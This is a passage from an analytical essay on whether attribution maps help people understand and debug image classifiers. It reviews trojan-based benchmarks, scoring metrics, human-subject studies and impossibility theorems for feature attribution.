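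The paper adds no new experiment on attribution, but it proposes that researchers run the same method on a randomised version of the network and treat the result as a null hypothesis. A finding would count only if it were clearly stronger than the result from the randomised network. For attribution, this could help settle how much a map has to change when the network is randomised. Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is that many interpretability questions have no unique answer, and the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is a small example.

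### A fault with a known location

A trojan lets researchers check whether an attribution map is right, because whoever planted the trojan knows what the network is responding to. Casper and colleagues planted trojans in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, by continuing its training on altered data. For the patch trojans, they added a picture 64 pixels square to one in every 3,000 images and gave those images a false label. They put the patches at random positions, and blurred the borders so that the network couldn't simply learn to spot a sharp edge. One patch, a smiley emoji, made the network label an image "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

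The attribution test used 100 images with patch triggers and 16 methods from the Captum library, ten gradient-based and six perturbation-based. It covered ResNet50 and VGG19, an older network with the same patch trojans. The test compared each map, with scores between −1 and 1, with a ground-truth mask equal to 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. An edge detector served as a trivial baseline.

The results differ between versions. In the February 2023 post, Casper used the average L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between map and mask. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion nearly always lost to a blank map. In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, Casper and colleagues used the Pearson correlation between map and mask and left the blank map out of the comparison. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector in that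 version, though the plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling beat it modestly on average.

An early draft of the paper still has the blank map, and only one method consistently beats it there, as in the post. That draft must have used a distance as well, because the correlation with a blank map is undefined. (Computing it would mean dividing by the standard deviation of the map's scores, which is zero.)

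### Why the measure matters

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the trigger covers 4,096 pixels, or 8.2% of the picture, and the other 46,080 lie outside it. If $A_i$ is the map's score for pixel $i$, the total L1 distance from the mask is

$$\sum_{\text{inside}} (1 - A_i) + \sum_{\text{outside}} |A_i| \;=\; 4096 - \sum_{\text{inside}} A_i + \sum_{\text{outside}} |A_i|$$

A blank map has a distance of 4,096. Another map beats it only if the summed score inside the trigger is larger than the summed absolute score outside. There are about 11 pixels outside for every pixel inside, so a faint haze over the background is enough to lose. Three invented maps show how far the two measures can disagree:

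| Map | L1 distance (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 4,096 | undefined |
| 0.5 on the trigger, 0.05 elsewhere | 4,352 | 1 |
| 1 on a single trigger pixel, 0 elsewhere | 4,095 | 0.015 |

A map that shows the trigger ten times brighter than everything else correlates perfectly with the trigger's true location, but it scores worse than a blank image on L1 distance. Casper acknowledged in the post that a map can suggest the trigger to a person without matching it exactly. He also wrote that a blank image is still a weak baseline, because a map with a single well-placed bright pixel scores better.

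L1 distance also favours faint maps. If a map is farther from the mask than a blank map is, halving all its scores always brings it closer. An edge detector marks outlines all over a picture, so some methods in the post may have beaten it only because their maps were fainter. This could explain why the edge detector became so much harder to beat when the measure changed.

Correlation ignores overall brightness, which makes it the better choice here. With a mask of ones and zeros, it equals

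$$r = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\; \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{A}_{\text{outside}}}{s}$$

where $p$ is the share of the image that the trigger covers, the bars denote average scores, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Its weakness is that positive and negative scores cancel out. If a method gives half the trigger's pixels a score of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, and everything else 0, the correlation is zero even though the trigger stands out plainly. This may be part of the reason why the plain gradient, which usually takes absolute values, was the only gradient-based method to beat the edge detector on average.

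The NeurIPS results also give more support than the post does to Rumbelow's argument that the known failures mainly concern methods that depend on a network's internals. Five of the six perturbation-based methods beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten gradient-based methods.

### How much the trojan test can settle

An earlier debugging test, in Lin, Lee and Celik's *What Do You See?* (2020), included occlusion, although Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of none that did. Lin, Lee and Celik planted triggers in 36 image classifiers and tested seven attribution methods. They drew a box around the most salient region of each map and measured its overlap with the trigger. They also restored the original pixels inside the box and checked whether the network returned to the correct label. This second measure comes closer to showing what the network used, because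 it measures the effect of changing the input.

Six of the seven methods failed to highlight the whole trigger. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image, did best at restoring the correct label, but no method was consistently best on overlap with the trigger. Occlusion did badly on large triggers at random positions, though it handled such triggers well in Casper's test. For ResNet50 and a trigger 60 pixels square, restoring the region that occlusion marked corrected the label for only 15% of images, compared with 87% for guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the randomisation tests.

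Lin and colleagues blame occlusion's poor result on its fixed windows. They ran every method on its default settings, so better settings might have helped. They also scored maps using boxes, while Casper used correlation. Occlusion's success in 2023 is weak evidence that it works in general, because a method that covers squares is well suited to finding a square patch. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features.

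The mask is also an imperfect record of what the network used. Lin and colleagues found that a network could still give the wrong label after they had replaced most of a trigger, so part of a trigger can be enough. A map that correctly marked only that part would score lower against a mask of the whole patch. Some of Casper's patch trojans also depended on the rest of the image. A green star made the network label wallets as orangutans but was not supposed to affect other images. A network that behaves this way uses both the star and the wallet, but scoring a map against the mask would count a marked wallet as an error.

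Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool, and they add on the project's website that methods which barely beat the edge detector aren't necessarily useless. But they also say in the paper that planted trojans tend to create a very strong link between trigger and response, so they may be easier to find than the faults that networks pick up by themselves, which makes the poor results look worse.

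In his AXRP interview with Casper, Filan objected that this is an odd way to look for trojans. An engineer who sees the network label a picture with a smiley emoji stuck on it as a bullfrog would already have reason to suspect the emoji without a heat map. The objection is fair if the test is meant to imitate debugging, though it also supports Casper's view that attribution helps only once someone already has the trigger. It matters less if the aim is just to check whether maps are accurate, because that requires a known answer, not a realistic search.

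The same benchmark was harder for feature synthesis, which had no images containing the triggers. With the best single method, people picked the right trigger from eight options 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

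## Do attribution maps help people more than looking at examples?

People may learn nothing from an accurate attribution map that they couldn't have learned more easily another way. Casper's post cites three papers on whether attribution methods help predict how a network will respond to certain inputs. He summarizes them as showing that some methods usually fail and others only occasionally succeed. But the papers measured different things, and only one had people predict a network's responses.

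### The three studies in the post

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two classifiers. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and made the predictions again. In a second test, they predicted how the classifier would respond to an altered input, first without an explanation of its original output and then with one. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so participants couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer.

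LIME raised accuracy on the personal records by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. On the reviews, it raised accuracy by one point, with a margin of error of almost ten points. The four other kinds of explanation had no clear effect on either dataset, although one that showed a similar known case improved predictions about altered inputs.

Casper's summary fits these results well, and the one success for LIME is uncertain. With ten combinations of method and dataset, a result that strong would turn up about 13% of the time even if no explanation helped. Practice may also account for some of the gain, because everyone first made the predictions without explanations. But people who used the other methods had the same practice and improved much less.

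In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The maps came from the plain gradient, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

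Testers gave a sound model a median rating of 4 with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and 3 with integrated gradients. They firmly rejected models with wrong training labels or a randomised top layer, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. They relied on the maps more when the model had learned a spurious feature, the background behind the dogs. Most said that the map did not highlight what they expected, and the median rating fell to 2 with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. It stayed at 3 with integrated gradients, and some testers still recommended the faulty model.

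This gives Casper's summary only partial support. The maps seem to have helped with the background fault, but all the testers had maps, so nobody knows how they would have done without them. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a network on images of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. They then showed it backgrounds with no animals, which it classified as expected 97% of the time, confirming without any attribution method that it relied on the backgrounds.

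The third paper has no human participants. Denain and Steinhardt (2022, *Auditing Visualizations*) compared 24 abnormal versions of ResNet50 with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random training seed. They computed maps for 50 images and measured how far each network's maps were from the normal networks' maps, using a distance that approximates how different two pictures look to people. A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if that network's maps were farther away than those of any normal network.

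The four attribution methods detected almost all the networks whose general accuracy had clearly dropped. They did worse on subtler faults. Integrated gradients detected all four networks trained on images with the class number printed in a corner, but only one of the six with trojans. Guided backpropagation detected two of the networks trained on printed numbers and four of those with trojans. No method detected any of the three networks trained without one class of images.

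Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether the maps looked most unusual on the images that set off the fault. For trojans, every attribution method ranked a random triggered image above a random clean one at least 94% of the time. But the maps explained whichever class the network chose, and the trigger changes that class, so comparing the networks' predictions would probably have picked out the same images. For the missing classes, the maps' results were mostly close to chance, even though the networks misclassified every image of the missing class. Checking accuracy class by class would have revealed that fault immediately.

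These results broadly agree with Casper's summary, and the missing classes are a good example of exemplar analysis outperforming attribution. Denain and Steinhardt made the tests easy on purpose, so they treat failures as strong evidence against a method and successes as weak evidence for it.

### Comparisons with examples

Casper wrote that he knew of no papers that had compared attribution with exemplar analysis. Hase and Bansal, whom he cites in the same post, came close, because their participants first made predictions from examples and outputs alone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had also compared attribution maps directly with example images in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (2021). Casper and colleagues' NeurIPS paper, published later in 2023, cites this study for a task on which attribution did worse.

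The 320 participants in the main study saw a photograph, the label a classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some got nothing else. Others also got a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of an image that keeps the class score highest. Another group got a heat map from a separate program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier, as a trivial baseline. The last group got the three most similar training images from the class the classifier had chosen.

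One task used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the other used only dog breeds. Two thirds of the images were ones the classifier got wrong, including some the researchers had altered to fool it. The table gives average accuracy.

| Added to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
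| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or the trivial baseline, and the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either the similar images or extremal perturbation than with the confidence score alone. Most people can't tell similar breeds apart, and both kinds of explanation made them more likely to accept the classifier's label.

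Nguyen and colleagues also estimated people's accuracy on unaltered photographs with the usual mix of easy and hard cases. For ImageNet, the estimate was about 85% with the confidence score alone and up to 89% with a heat map added. But the trivial baseline was among the maps that helped, so people may have benefited just from having the main object pointed out. In a test of 11 machine learning researchers, those shown similar images scored 77% and those shown Grad-CAM scored 68%, but groups of five or six are too small to establish much.

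This study is good evidence that maps can help people less than examples do, but it isn't quite the comparison Casper wanted. The participants judged whether one label was correct, which they could often do from their own knowledge of the object, rather than trying to learn what the classifier responds to. The program also used the classifier's internal features to help pick the similar images, so they weren't just a sample from a dataset.

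### Tasks where maps helped

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, came closer to testing the redundancy claim, more than a year before Casper's post. They recruited 1,150 people online and taught them to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five new images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven others. Some also saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the tests. People without maps studied the same images and answers, so they were doing a simple form of exemplar analysis. A control group saw maps that highlight visually striking parts of an image without using the classifier.

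In the first of three tasks, the classifier was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the classifier often confused. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Seen while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
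|---|---|---|---|
| Images and answers only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Maps that ignore the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with leaves, but no method helped with foxes.

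Colin and colleagues tried to explain why the maps helped more on some tasks than others. A standard measure of how faithful the maps were to the classifier did not predict how much they helped, and the maps' visual complexity did not predict it consistently. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. An attribution map shows where the classifier found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. A person can see that the highlighted ground behind a wolf is snow, but if the map highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the ears' width, shape or colour matters. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, and the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

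The husky result is the strongest evidence against the claim that maps are redundant, because Grad-CAM users did 21 points better than people given the same images and answers without maps. Still, the comparison group was a weak stand-in for Casper's engineer, because it consisted of online workers who looked at 15 images that someone else had chosen. An engineer could sort hundreds of images by the classifier's answer and might well notice the snow. The fox task is also the most like ordinary debugging, since its aim was to understand why a good classifier made mistakes.

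### What some maps can't guarantee

Some methods have a limitation that better training for users can't fix. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

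One feature is enough to see the problem. Take a reference value of 0, an actual value of 1 and three possible models:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = \min(2x, 1), \qquad f_3(x) = \min(3x, 2 - x)$$

All three models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual value. Completeness requires the scores to add up to that difference, so the feature's score is 1 in each model. But if $x$ rises slightly above 1, the first model's output rises, the second's stays the same and the third's falls. If $x$ were an applicant's income and the output were the chance of getting a loan, the applicant could not learn from the score whether earning more would help. They could learn this from the derivative, which is 1, 0 and −1 for the three models. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

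The theorem covers any question about how the output responds when a feature changes within some range of its present value. Suppose a user looks at the score and decides whether the model is sensitive to the feature. Let sensitivity be the probability that the user correctly says yes, and specificity the probability that the user correctly says no, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

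A coin toss gives 1/2 for both, which reaches this limit. The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to include functions like the three above, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

This is a worst-case result, so the methods might still work on the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data but were also close to guessing on images. However, the image tests treated single pixels as features, whereas people read heat maps by region. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail.

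The theorem also doesn't cover occlusion, which isn't complete, as its scores for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ show. What Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is a more thorough version of the same idea: change the feature many times and run the model each time. Suppose a change of at most $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes faster than $L$ times the input. The output must then differ from its original value over a stretch about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so $n$ random trials find a difference with probability

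$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a 92% chance of success, and a model that ignores the feature never causes a false alarm. The number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features. With the same settings, a ten-pixel watermark requires about 20,000 trials to exceed a 90% chance of success.

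### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have done little to settle the question. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested experts working with a model that explains its predictions through named concepts. Experts who also had saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those without them. The sample was small, and even a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.09, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The experiment also tested the maps only as an addition to another kind of explanation.

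Other studies measure things that are easier to test than usefulness. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether plain gradient maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings may be a poor measure of usefulness, since Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly made better predictions with it. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a more objective test, in which 200 people looked at a heat map over a photograph of several objects and identified the class it was meant to explain. This tests whether people can read the map, which they must do for it to help them, but it doesn't compare the map with anything else they might use.

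### Would test inputs reveal the same things?

The experiments can't settle Casper's argument that test inputs reveal whatever attribution does, because people may do badly with either approach for reasons of their own. An invented case, which takes the example of the Pomeranian and its ball further, shows what each approach could reveal to a perfect analyst. Suppose that every horse photograph in a test set has a source tag in the corner and no other photograph does. This is a stricter version of the fault that Lapuschkin and colleagues found, where only some of the horse pictures had tags. Four networks could all get every test image right:

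| Image | Uses the horse | Uses the tag | Needs both | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and tag (in the test set) | horse | horse | horse | horse |
| Neither (in the test set) | other | other | other | other |
| Horse with the tag covered | horse | other | other | horse |
| Tag with the horse covered | other | horse | other | horse |

The first two rows are identical for all four networks, so even careful study of the test set and the networks' answers cannot tell them apart. The last two rows distinguish all four, so the redundancy claim, taken literally, is false for occlusion and other perturbation-based methods.

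An occlusion map would still mislead someone about the fourth network. Covering just the tag or just the horse leaves the answer unchanged, so both could get a score near zero even though the network relies on them. The analyst would have to cover both at once to see that reliance.

Casper could reply that a person can cover the tag without any attribution method, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did to confirm their finding. This takes a few minutes in an image editor, and the result is easier to interpret than a heat map. But the person first has to suspect the tag, whereas occlusion tries every patch, including ones nobody would think to cover. This matters most when the spurious feature is one people tend to overlook. A short program that covers each part of the image in turn is already a form of occlusion. If using one counts as exemplar analysis, there is little left to disagree about for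 this kind of method, though this argument doesn't support integrated gradients or guided backpropagation.

Neither approach helps with a trigger that is absent from the data. Suppose someone plants a trojan in the first network, so that a green star makes it output "horse", and no photograph contains a green star. The network's outputs could stay the same on every test image and on every copy with a patch covered, and its occlusion maps would then be the same too. Denain and Steinhardt make a similar point about their own tests, which supplied the images that set off each fault, whereas in real use somebody has to anticipate those inputs.
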